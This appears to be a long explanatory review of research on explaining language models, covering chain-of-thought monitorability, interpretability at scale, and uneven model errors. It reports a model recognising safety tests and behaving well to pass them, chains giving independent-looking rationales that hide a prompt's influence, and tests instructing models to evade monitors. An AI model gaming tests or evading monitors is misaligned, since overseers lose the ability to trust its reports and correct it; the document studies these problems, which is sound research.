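For safety, developers rely on monitors, usually other language models, that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. A chain is monitorable if a reader can use it to work out the relevant facts about what the model did. It doesn't have to be a full explanation. For example, it may only need to show whether the model cheated on a test, not how it solved the rest.

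According to OpenAI, the chains of thought of GPT-6 Astra are substantially less monitorable than those of its earlier models. To measure this, OpenAI had Astra do a task and then asked a monitor a question about it, such as whether a hint had affected the answer, which steps the model had taken, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The score depends on both how many real cases the monitor detects and how many false ones it correctly rules out. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol for most chain-of-thought lengths.

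Most of the difference arose because Astra writes less. More of its chains were empty or nearly empty, and they often omitted the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the gap mostly disappeared for longer chains. That is only partly reassuring, because with both models set to medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's.

In two sets of tests, the gap remained even for long chains. OpenAI's changes to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the chain gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", which made the influence hard to detect. Turpin and colleagues reported the same failure in 2023, in models far less capable than Astra. Mayne and colleagues expect tests with planted cues to become useless as the cues stop influencing models, but evidently that has not happened yet. Oddly, in the set on health questions, Astra's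 final answers cited the cue more often than Sol's did, an improvement that a reader who looked only at the chain would have missed.

Astra can also do much more without a chain of thought. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold in length, measured by how long they take people. When a model solves a problem in a single pass, there is no reasoning text to read, so researchers have to study its activations instead. Astra is also better at following instructions about its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied only 1.7% of the time and Sol 16.1%, but Astra did so 60.9% of the time. The text can reveal less about how a model reached its answer when the model can vary that text more freely without spoiling the answer.

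OpenAI doesn't know why this changed. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the chains in training, and it doubts that changes to the network's design caused it. It found that the ability to control the chain rose along with the ability to do without one. Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra uses a "looped transformer", a design that can do more of its reasoning internally before it writes anything, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this.

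OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that much of the evidence for the decline comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But the short chains and the independent-looking rationales occurred without any such instruction, so those results matter more to someone who wants to know why the model gave an answer. OpenAI has also seen no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so its chain should still be informative on tasks it can't do without one.

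Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models" but says its chains are still legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning when it tests its models, though less in more powerful ones. The companies use different tests and definitions, so nobody can tell from these reports whose chains of thought are the most reliable. Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests, because they would need access to the raw chains.

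### How researchers use chains of thought

Many researchers treat the chain of thought as an explanation without testing it. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent preprints, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts and were at least eight pages long. They used GPT-4o to rate, from excerpts, how much each paper relied on the chain being an accurate account of the model's reasoning. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim relied on this. Most of these used the chain as part of their method, for example to diagnose a model's errors, and 3.1% of all papers relied on it for safety or oversight. Another 15.2% presented it to readers as an explanation but did not build on it.

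The share was higher in fields where mistakes can do serious harm, at 14 of 35 papers in medicine and 14 of 37 on autonomous robots and vehicles, though it was only 3 of 13 in law and finance. The percentages are rough because the samples are small and a language model given only excerpts will misjudge some papers. The survey ends before most of the 2026 results, but the share showed no sign of falling even though the evidence from Turpin and colleagues was available throughout the period.

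One medical system estimates the likelihood of lung cancer from a chest CT scan and writes out its reasoning step by step, in line with clinical guidelines. The text shows that the model can state the guidelines, but not that they determined the diagnosis, because the model could have relied on an irrelevant feature of the scan and written the same text. Barez and colleagues consider chains of thought useful for communication and monitoring, and don't want researchers to give them up. They ask anyone who presents one as an explanation to test whether it is faithful and publish the result next to the claim.

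## How model size changes the difficulty

Larger language models contain more to describe, and in toy networks the number of valid circuits rose steeply with width. But most people who ask for an explanation want to know why a model gave one particular answer, and it is less obvious that explaining a single answer gets harder as models grow.

### The argument from scale

In *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models*, Tan and Liu (2025) argue that scale makes it impossible to explain these models in terms people can understand. A model with a trillion parameters can be in a practically unlimited number of internal states, but people have a limited number of concepts for describing them. The usual tools for simplifying a model, such as decision trees and probes, are orders of magnitude smaller than the model, so they must leave a lot out. Researchers could use an even larger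 model to write the explanations, but that model would also need to be explained.

An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can absorb takes up less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make this comparison in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* and argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

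Like Suzuki and Wang's theorem, this is a good argument against complete explanations but a much weaker one against explaining a single answer. A more capable network also isn't always more complicated to describe. For example, the small network that learned modular addition became easier to describe once training had removed its memorised answers.

Tan and Liu offer no measurements. Cheng raised the same objection to larger explainer models, and the same answer applies, since researchers can test the explanation itself. One of the projects they cite includes such a test.

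### Automatic labels for neurons

That 2023 project, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2. OpenAI tested each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on other text, a method Korznikov and colleagues later applied to autoencoder features. The score was usually the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

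Most descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8. The scores "plummet" as the explained model grows, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of lecture notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024) that covers the project.

This is direct evidence for the common claim, but the scores depend on more than model size. Larger explainer models wrote better descriptions, and GPT-4 still did worse than people, so some of the low scores were due to the explainer. OpenAI also suggested that larger models might score badly because later layers are harder to explain.

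The choice of what to label also made a big difference. Neurons in layer 10 had an average score of 0.147 on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages. When the researchers searched the same layer for directions that were easy to describe, the average rose to 0.718. The model's size hadn't changed, so much of the difficulty came from labelling individual neurons. However, the search looked for directions with high scores, and a direction that is easy to describe may play no part in the model's computation.

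Researchers later switched to sparse autoencoders to find such directions, and these work on much larger models. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic, the company he runs, found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He also thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of the total. The billion is a guess, but the lack of features for some London boroughs that Claude knows also suggests that the list is far from complete. Researchers can label many more parts of a large model than they could in 2023, but a full inventory still looks a long way off.

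### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether methods developed on small models would work on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The paper studied how Chinchilla gives the letter of the correct option in multiple-choice questions.

Smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do this. With four options, the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about what guessing would give, compared with 68% for the largest. The 7-billion version did slightly better, at 32%, when the researchers scored the text of the options instead of the letters, which suggests that it could identify some correct answers but not match them to letters. A smaller model would have been easier to study, but it would not have contained the mechanism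 the researchers wanted to explain.

Because the residual stream is a running total, they could calculate what each component added directly to the score of each letter:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}}\, W_U\, f$$

Here $f$ is the component's output, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for words, and RMS is a scaling factor that the model applies just before that step. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. Of these components, 45 (fewer than 1%) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions to the right letter. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 with their outputs from a different question, the model mostly gave the right letter for that other question.

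The most interesting components were the "correct letter" heads. Earlier heads move information about the correct option from its text to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads use this information to find the matching letter and raise its score. The researchers could compress the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that these dimensions represented a position in a list, such as "the second item".

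To test the guess, the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P. The compressed heads then recovered only a third to a half of the performance they should have, so they represent something partly general and partly tied to A, B, C and D. When the researchers used the numbers 1 to 4 instead, the model itself did badly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

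Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this result as evidence against mechanistic interpretability. They say it took months of work to find components that explain the task only in part. Both criticisms are fair, but the standard methods did work on a model about 600 times as large as GPT-2 Small. The study also explains part of how attention heads find the right letter, which attribution graphs leave out because they freeze attention. It does not explain how Chinchilla determined which answer was correct, which the researchers left for later work.

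### Do larger models follow their written steps?

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is less useful as an explanation if the model would have given the same answer without it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that on many tasks, larger models depended less on their chains of thought, so their written reasoning could be a weaker explanation of their answers.

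Bentham and colleagues repeated the tests on three families of models in 2024 and questioned what they measured. Suppose a small model tends to answer "A" whatever the question. It will often give the same answer with and without its chain, so the test will classify it as ignoring its reasoning. After the researchers corrected for such habits, small models looked much more faithful. The corrected measure also closely tracked accuracy ($R^2 = 0.74$, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so it may have been measuring how good the models were at the task.

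*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, October 2026) reported a trend in the opposite direction. The test uses a puzzle in which every correct step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to track them through up to 24 swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each one. Xin then changes one written arrangement to a different valid one and lets the model continue.

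For example, the boxes start as A, B, C, D, and the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2, which gives B, A, C, D. Xin replaces this with C, D, A, B. If the next swap exchanges boxes 2 and 3, a model that relies on the text will write C, A, D, B. A model that has kept track of the boxes internally could ignore the change and write B, C, A, D.

Xin tested 25 open models on 1,800 problems each. These are the results for the Qwen3 models that had gone through post-training:

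| Parameters | Two-swap problems solved without written steps | Own steps correct up to the point of the edit | Runs that followed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.7% | 22.5% | 17.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 23.3% | 93.4% | 85.4% |
| 4 billion | 46.3% | 96.2% | 91.3% |
| 8 billion | 44.7% | 88.8% | 94.1% |
| 14 billion | 58.3% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

The other two families with a range of sizes, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, showed the same rise. Post-training made little difference to models that could already do the puzzle.

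However, Bentham and colleagues' objection also applies here. Across all 25 models, following the edit correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with getting the steps right. A model that cannot track the boxes cannot follow a false arrangement correctly either. When the smallest Qwen3 model failed to follow an edit, it usually produced another wrong arrangement or no usable answer. If it had ignored the text and kept track internally, it would have returned to the true arrangement, which it rarely did.

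Xin tried to correct for this by counting only problems on which the model's own steps were correct up to the edit. Among the 12 models that could do the puzzle reasonably well, larger ones still followed the edit more often. The correction is incomplete, because a weak model that was right up to the edit could still make mistakes afterwards. The results show that capable models use what they have written, but they are weaker evidence that small models ignore it.

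Xin reconciles the two trends by pointing to differences in task difficulty. On the questions Lanham and colleagues used, a large model could often find the answer without a chain of thought. In the box puzzle, no model did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps unless it wrote out the steps. If Xin is right, larger models rely less on their written reasoning when a task is easy for them, and more when they need it.

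That is probably part of the answer, but Xin's figures suggest it isn't all of it. The largest Qwen3 model solved 58% of the two-swap problems without writing anything, yet it failed to follow the edit in only seven or eight of its 1,800 runs. Even if all of those failures were on the 300 two-swap problems, it followed the edit in at least 97% of them. So it followed the edited text even on problems it could often solve without writing anything.

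The kind of edit may explain this. A false arrangement of boxes looks normal, so the model can detect it only by redoing the earlier swaps. A mistake in a mathematical argument often contradicts numbers in the question, which the model can still use. Xin, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found in 2026 that larger models were better at recovering from mistakes inserted into mathematical reasoning. A larger model could be better both at continuing from a valid step and at noticing a bad one.

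It is still unclear what happens in the largest models. Xin tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters and switched off Qwen3's longer reasoning mode. Xin also cites Wang and colleagues, who found with their MonitorBench tests that more capable models tend to be harder to monitor, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. A model can also follow its written steps without disclosing everything that influenced them. Young found in 2026 that training method and model family were better predictors than size of whether a model would mention a hint. However, the smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested gave unusually misleading explanations of its answers.

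### Looking inside production models

Researchers have recently found simpler ways to study the models that companies sell. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. The lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later in the text.

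The researchers make a tiny change to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at some layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and calculate how much this changes the final layer at that position or a later one, $t'$. They average the effect over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by the matrix $J_\ell$ gives a rough prediction of its effect on the final layer. The model's last step then converts this prediction into scores for words. Averaging over prompts shows what the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, which may differ from what it outputs for a particular prompt.

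When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted to five. But the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. In other cases, it showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or a prompt injection in search results, which is text planted to override a model's instructions.

These words seem to matter to the model's reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the part of the activations that the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but performed poorly on more complex reasoning. They compare the suppressed part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available to many processes in the brain. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences.

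The method needs only one matrix per layer, so researchers don't have to compile a list of millions of features first. But it leaves out most of what the model represents, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. These already have names, so the method can't show whether large models rely on concepts that people lack. The list of words it produces also doesn't show how the model got from one to the next.

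Developers have started to use such methods to check models before release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5. In the company's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model was often recognising the tests and behaving well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being in a test. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

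This explains the suspiciously good results by identifying a cause and changing it, much as switching Texas to California did. But the change could have had side effects, and the DeepMind team says ruling these out is a central difficulty. The Jacobian lens provides some further support. It showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during tests, and removing the corresponding representations could also bring out harmful behaviour. The researchers didn't need anything close to a full account of the model in either case.

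### Models trained to be readable

Researchers can change the model instead of developing better tools. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a small model that keeps only its strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. The researchers had a language model label 100 of its neurons, then tested how well the labels predicted when each neuron was active. The labels scored 0.866 on average, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would score 0.5.

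Most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than from having more neurons, since an ordinary model as wide as the sparse one scored only 0.667. But the sparse model needed eight times the width setting of an ordinary model to predict text equally well. As with autoencoder features, good labels don't show that the model's computations are easy to follow.

The DeepMind team sees some progress on models of this kind but no sign that they will become efficient enough to compete with the most advanced models. For now, these models are more useful for studying how networks can work than for explaining the models people use.

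### How much should researchers try to explain?

These partial successes have left researchers divided about what to aim for. Amodei wants something like a brain scan for AI, a check that is highly likely to find problems such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. He argues that testing a model's behaviour is not enough, because a deceptive model would try to pass the tests. In 2025, he expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of being able to detect most problems by 2027. He also worried that AI might advance too fast for interpretability to be ready in time.

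Hendrycks and Hiscott think this approach starts at the wrong level and that researchers should look for patterns across many neurons instead. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Large language models are complex systems too, with huge numbers of weakly connected parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott also list a decade of promising methods whose results did not hold up. For example, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different set of sentences.

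The weather comparison supports studying models at a higher level, but it doesn't show that mechanisms can't be found there. A meteorologist who explains a storm by a front and a drop in pressure is describing causes. A causal abstraction also describes causes in a network, and its variables can be spread over as many neurons as necessary. Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that short explanations miss the rare cases where things often go wrong. That is a serious problem, but it affects high-level explanations at least as much as detailed ones.

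Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, takes a position between the two. The team once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks and spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It now says it was disappointed by the progress, including its own, and that it learned little from measuring how well autoencoders reconstructed activations. It learned more from testing them on practical tasks, where they often did worse than simpler methods but were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

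The team therefore recommends choosing a task with a measurable result and trying the simplest method first. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, the direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" and argued for using several methods that each add some confidence. The team does not rule out that more ambitious work could succeed, and thinks some researchers should continue it.

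In practice, the three positions overlap. Amodei's scan would not have to explain everything a model does, and the direction subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 is close to the kind of high-level pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying. Their proponents disagree mainly about whether studying circuits in detail will produce useful results soon enough to justify so much of the field's effort. The results so far support Nanda's caution. But a method can succeed at a practical task without explaining much. For example, a probe may reliably detect that a model is lying without showing why.

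Some tasks measure understanding more directly. The DeepMind team recommends an exercise in which researchers train a hidden goal into a model and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. Amodei describes a similar exercise at Anthropic, in which several teams found the planted problem, some with the help of interpretability tools. As with planted hints, the organisers know the right answer, but a planted goal may be easier to find than one a model picked up in ordinary training.

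## Inconsistent and uneven errors in large models

People are most likely to want an explanation when a model does something that seems illogical. It may give different answers to the same question, fail an easy question after solving one that defeats most people, or change its answer because of an irrelevant detail. These faults need different explanations. If the answer changes from one attempt to the next, the immediate cause may just be random sampling, but an error the model makes every time must come from its parameters or the prompt.

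### Different answers to the same question

Some variation is inevitable when software samples each token at random, because one unusual word early in a chain of thought can send the rest in another direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from variation of this kind. They used a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

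The bias is the error in the model's average answer, and the variance measures how far individual attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions $q_i$,

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}$$

Suppose a model answers a question with four options ten times. It picks the right option six times and the three wrong ones twice, once and once. If we write the right answer as $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, the model's average answer is $(0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$. The Brier score measures error as the squared distance between such lists, so

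$$\text{bias}^2 = 0.4^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.22$$

The squared distance from the average is 0.22 for each of the six right answers, 1.02 for each of the two answers that chose the same wrong option, and 1.22 for each of the other two. The variance is the mean of these ten numbers, 0.58. The total error is 0.80, and error-incoherence is 0.58 / 0.80 = 0.725. A model that always picked the same wrong option would score 0, so a very bad model can have a low score.

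Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general knowledge exams, programming problems, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts per question. For the exams, they put ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and sampled three answers with each, so their figures include the effect of changing the prompt as well as chance. Their main results use a measure of error other than the Brier score, but both measures gave similar patterns.

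Error-incoherence rose in every setting as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on the general knowledge exam, but Llama 3's errors did not become less consistent on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

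The measure may account for part of this pattern. Suppose a model always chooses between the right option and one wrong option, and is right with probability $p$. The squared bias is then $2(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $2p(1-p)$, so error-incoherence is exactly $p$. If the model goes from never being right to being right half the time, its error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5. This could easily happen on hard questions as models grow. On easy questions, a strong model may have only a few errors left, and if it makes those every time, its error-incoherence will fall.

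Averaging several attempts, known as ensembling, reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. In the worked example, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.58 to 0.145 and reduce error-incoherence to about 0.40. Ensembling is impractical when a model acts in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also lowered error-incoherence slightly, except for Sonnet 4.

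### What inconsistent errors predict

Hägele and colleagues also expect that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the user RobertM objects that the measure does not reflect how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely incoherent by this definition, although it hardly ever fails. RobertM also considers the results on model size mixed at best, and thinks they cannot support conclusions about superintelligent systems.

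In replies to RobertM's post, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that their own blog post had overstated some implications. They revised both the blog post and the paper. But one of them defended the forecast, arguing that trends measured in small models have often continued in much larger ones. He also thought that a model whose rare failures vary at random would be safer than one that fails consistently, because random failures would not combine to advance a goal.

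*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the central result. A long argument can make more of the answer options seem plausible than a short one, so attempts with longer reasoning might vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model is answering.

The correlation between long reasoning and inconsistent errors seems well established, at least for models from 2025. The forecast is much less certain, because most of the evidence comes from exam questions and programming tasks with known right answers. A model with a wrong goal might behave very consistently in situations that no exam covers. Hägele and colleagues themselves worry that consistent errors would dominate if developers trained a capable model towards a badly chosen objective.

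Inconsistent errors also limit how far an explanation generalises. An attribution graph describes one run on one prompt. If the model would have answered differently on another attempt, the graph may correctly explain the answer it gave but not show how it usually behaves.

### Success on hard questions, failure on easy ones

People generally assume that someone who can solve hard problems can also solve easy ones of the same kind. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that this is unsafe to assume of language models. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too, but even the larger and more heavily trained models made some mistakes in every range of easy questions, and people could not reliably catch them. Larger models also tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding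 a question, as Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a data research group, explained to Science Media Centre Spain.

Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of the same faults in o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but all of these models are now old. Newer models have nearly closed the gap in school mathematics. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, for which official statistics give the share of students who got each one wrong. With reasoning enabled, GPT-5.1 solved 93.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 99.4%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore missed only about two questions, which leaves little room for uneven performance.

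Models that still made mistakes often made them on unexpected questions. The share of students who failed a question explained only 18% of the variation in how often models solved it. Two models could have nearly the same total score even though one failed on questions that students found hard and the other on questions they found easy. Students take the exam under time pressure, which models do not face in the same way, so what is hard for students would not perfectly match what is hard for models even if models reasoned exactly as people do.

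Much larger gaps remain in tasks with images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao et al., July 2026) presents a test of 85 questions that require repeated looking, such as following a tangled rope to its end or counting the separate patches of grass in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 got 9 questions right (11%), and Claude Fable 5, which topped many reasoning and coding leaderboards, got 3 (4%). Versions that could write and run their own image analysis code scored between 25% and 51%.

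Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to how the models process images. A person looks back at the rope after every crossing, whereas the software typically encodes the picture once and the model has to reason from that encoding. If they are right, the mistakes come from a poor encoding of the picture rather than from faulty logic. The test predates GPT-6 Astra, so it cannot show how far the newest models have improved.

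Large models also still fail at text tasks. *BrainBench* (2026) put 100 trick questions that test common sense to eight Claude and GPT models. Every model got ten of the questions right on every attempt and three wrong on every attempt. Questions from both groups fell within the same category of trick, so knowing the category was not enough to predict the result. The questions were meant to be trivial for people, but the study did not test them on people.

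Uneven performance can also favour the model. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements got wrong. The researchers inspected these cases but could not find a single reason for the model's success.

### Where uneven ability comes from

This pattern is commonly called "jagged intelligence", a term usually credited to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that users cannot see where a model is weak. Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in usefulness if users can tell when to trust one of them but not the other.

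Researchers rarely know which intermediate facts a large model needs for a task, so it is hard to explain why the model fails on one question and succeeds on a similar one. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) therefore used small networks and a task whose intermediate steps were known. To make good predictions, a network had to sort part of its input into categories. Training rewarded only the final predictions, and the networks learned only the aspects of the categories that usually mattered for those predictions.

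On ordinary inputs, the networks' average error was less than one-thirtieth of the limit the researchers had set for good performance. But on specially constructed inputs, their predicted probabilities could be wrong by about 25 percentage points. The misclassifications clustered around the boundaries between categories, where a small difference in the input changes the right answer. The imperfect categories explained some, but not all, of the networks' failures.

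This supports a simple explanation, that ability is uneven because training produces a method that works on typical inputs but fails at points nobody has checked. The partial rules that language models use for arithmetic could fail in the same way. But the experiment shows only that uneven ability can arise like this, and the causes in a large model may be different.

### Changes in wording and format

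A model's answer can depend on how a question is presented. Hägele and colleagues found an example by accident when they tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on the science exam. The prompts contained example questions with answers but no reasoning. The two models often copied this format, skipped their own reasoning and did worse, so the researchers removed the examples. Qwen3, which its developers had trained specifically to reason before answering, did not have this problem.

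A language model is trained to continue text, so examples without reasoning make it more likely to answer without reasoning. This helps explain the mistake, which can seem illogical if we think of the examples as information about science, since they contained nothing false.

Zhou and colleagues listed sensitivity to wording among the faults that persisted in late-2024 models. Current models are still somewhat sensitive to it, since planted cues swayed GPT-6 Astra.

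### Irrelevant details in arithmetic

Extra information can have a similar effect. According to *GSM-SEM* (2026), Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to simple arithmetic problems in 2023 and found that models often used them in their calculations. Suppose Anna picks 40 apples, five of them smaller than the rest, and gives away 12. She has 28 left, but a model might also subtract the five small ones and answer 23.

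A model could fail here because the prompt is longer, because it contains another number, or because the model treats the clause as part of the problem. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these possibilities by comparing irrelevant clauses with neutral filler text of the same length. Filler without numbers had no detectable effect. Filler that contained the same number as the irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, and the clause itself lowered it by about 10. So the number alone accounted for part of the drop, but the models also seem to have wrongly treated the clause as an instruction to calculate something.

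The drop was about as large when the models wrote out their reasoning as when they answered directly. The reasoning models of 2025 remained highly accurate on Shi and colleagues' original problems, but *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that irrelevant details in Bengali school problems still misled Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Models may also succeed on a well-known test because developers have trained them for it, so a new type of distraction is more informative than an old one.

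*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) tested five OpenAI models on ordinary word problems and on nonsensical ones, where a good answer would point out that the problem makes no sense. One of the models, o3, solved all 213 ordinary problems in all five attempts, but it also answered 29% of the nonsensical ones as if nothing were wrong. Ordinary tests would never have revealed this, because every question in them has an answer.

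### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more time to think makes a model less likely, rather than more likely, to notice that a detail is irrelevant. In one, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, includes as many as five distracting statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have (the answer is always two).

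Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. It often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distracting numbers and tried to use them. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on these questions.

But o3 had trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. One prompt mentions that in a room of $n$ people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but the models tended to recognise the birthday problem and start on a complicated solution. Adding more distractions improved o3's accuracy, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. This makes sense if the model was matching the question to one it remembered, though it might baffle a person who saw only the results.

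Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Showing the model examples of real students and their grades largely corrected the mistake.

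The researchers either told the model how much to reason or let it decide and compared its shorter and longer attempts. Accuracy often fell more steeply with longer reasoning when the model decided. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the fruit questions fell from 70% in its shortest attempts to 30% in its longest, but there was no such drop when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. A model may write more because it is already confused, in which case long reasoning is a symptom of the error. The decline in Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence that longer reasoning reduces accuracy, because it also appeared when the researchers set the amount.

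Hägele and colleagues' results fit this interpretation. Models were much less consistent on attempts that happened to run long, but deliberately allowing them more reasoning usually made them slightly more consistent.

Extra reasoning usually does no harm. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, and on the Korean exam, reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 8.8% to 93.2%. But on some of the easier questions, Park and colleagues found that extra reasoning led a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. They tested models released as late as the end of 2025, so the problem persisted in models newer than those Gema and colleagues studied, though how common it is in the newest systems is uncertain.

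### Comparison with human error

People make all these kinds of mistakes too. They change their minds when asked the same question twice, and many react differently to a 90% chance of survival than to a 10% chance of death. In a well-known classroom problem, a ship carries a certain number of sheep and goats, and the question is how old the captain is. Many children answer by adding up the animals, because they have learned that a school problem always has an answer and uses all the numbers given. A model trained on school problems could easily have picked up the same habits.

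Some tasks are also difficult for both people and models. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) used computer code deliberately made hard to read. Four small reasoning models tended to fail on the same tasks as people, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47, but models without reasoning training showed almost no relationship. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven types of difficult sentence. One reasoning model's ranking was close to the human one, with a correlation of 0.857. The main difference was that models had more trouble with sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which readers first take "man" for a noun and then have to start again.

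Models' errors can also resemble human errors in content. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) studied coloured grid puzzles where the solver must work out a rule from examples. The researchers wrote short programs that reproduced each wrong answer, then trained classifiers to tell from these programs whether a person or a model had made the error. The classifiers had more difficulty with stronger models, which suggests that as models improve, their remaining errors look more human. The models' errors were also systematic, so the description of AI as a "hot mess" does not fit every task.

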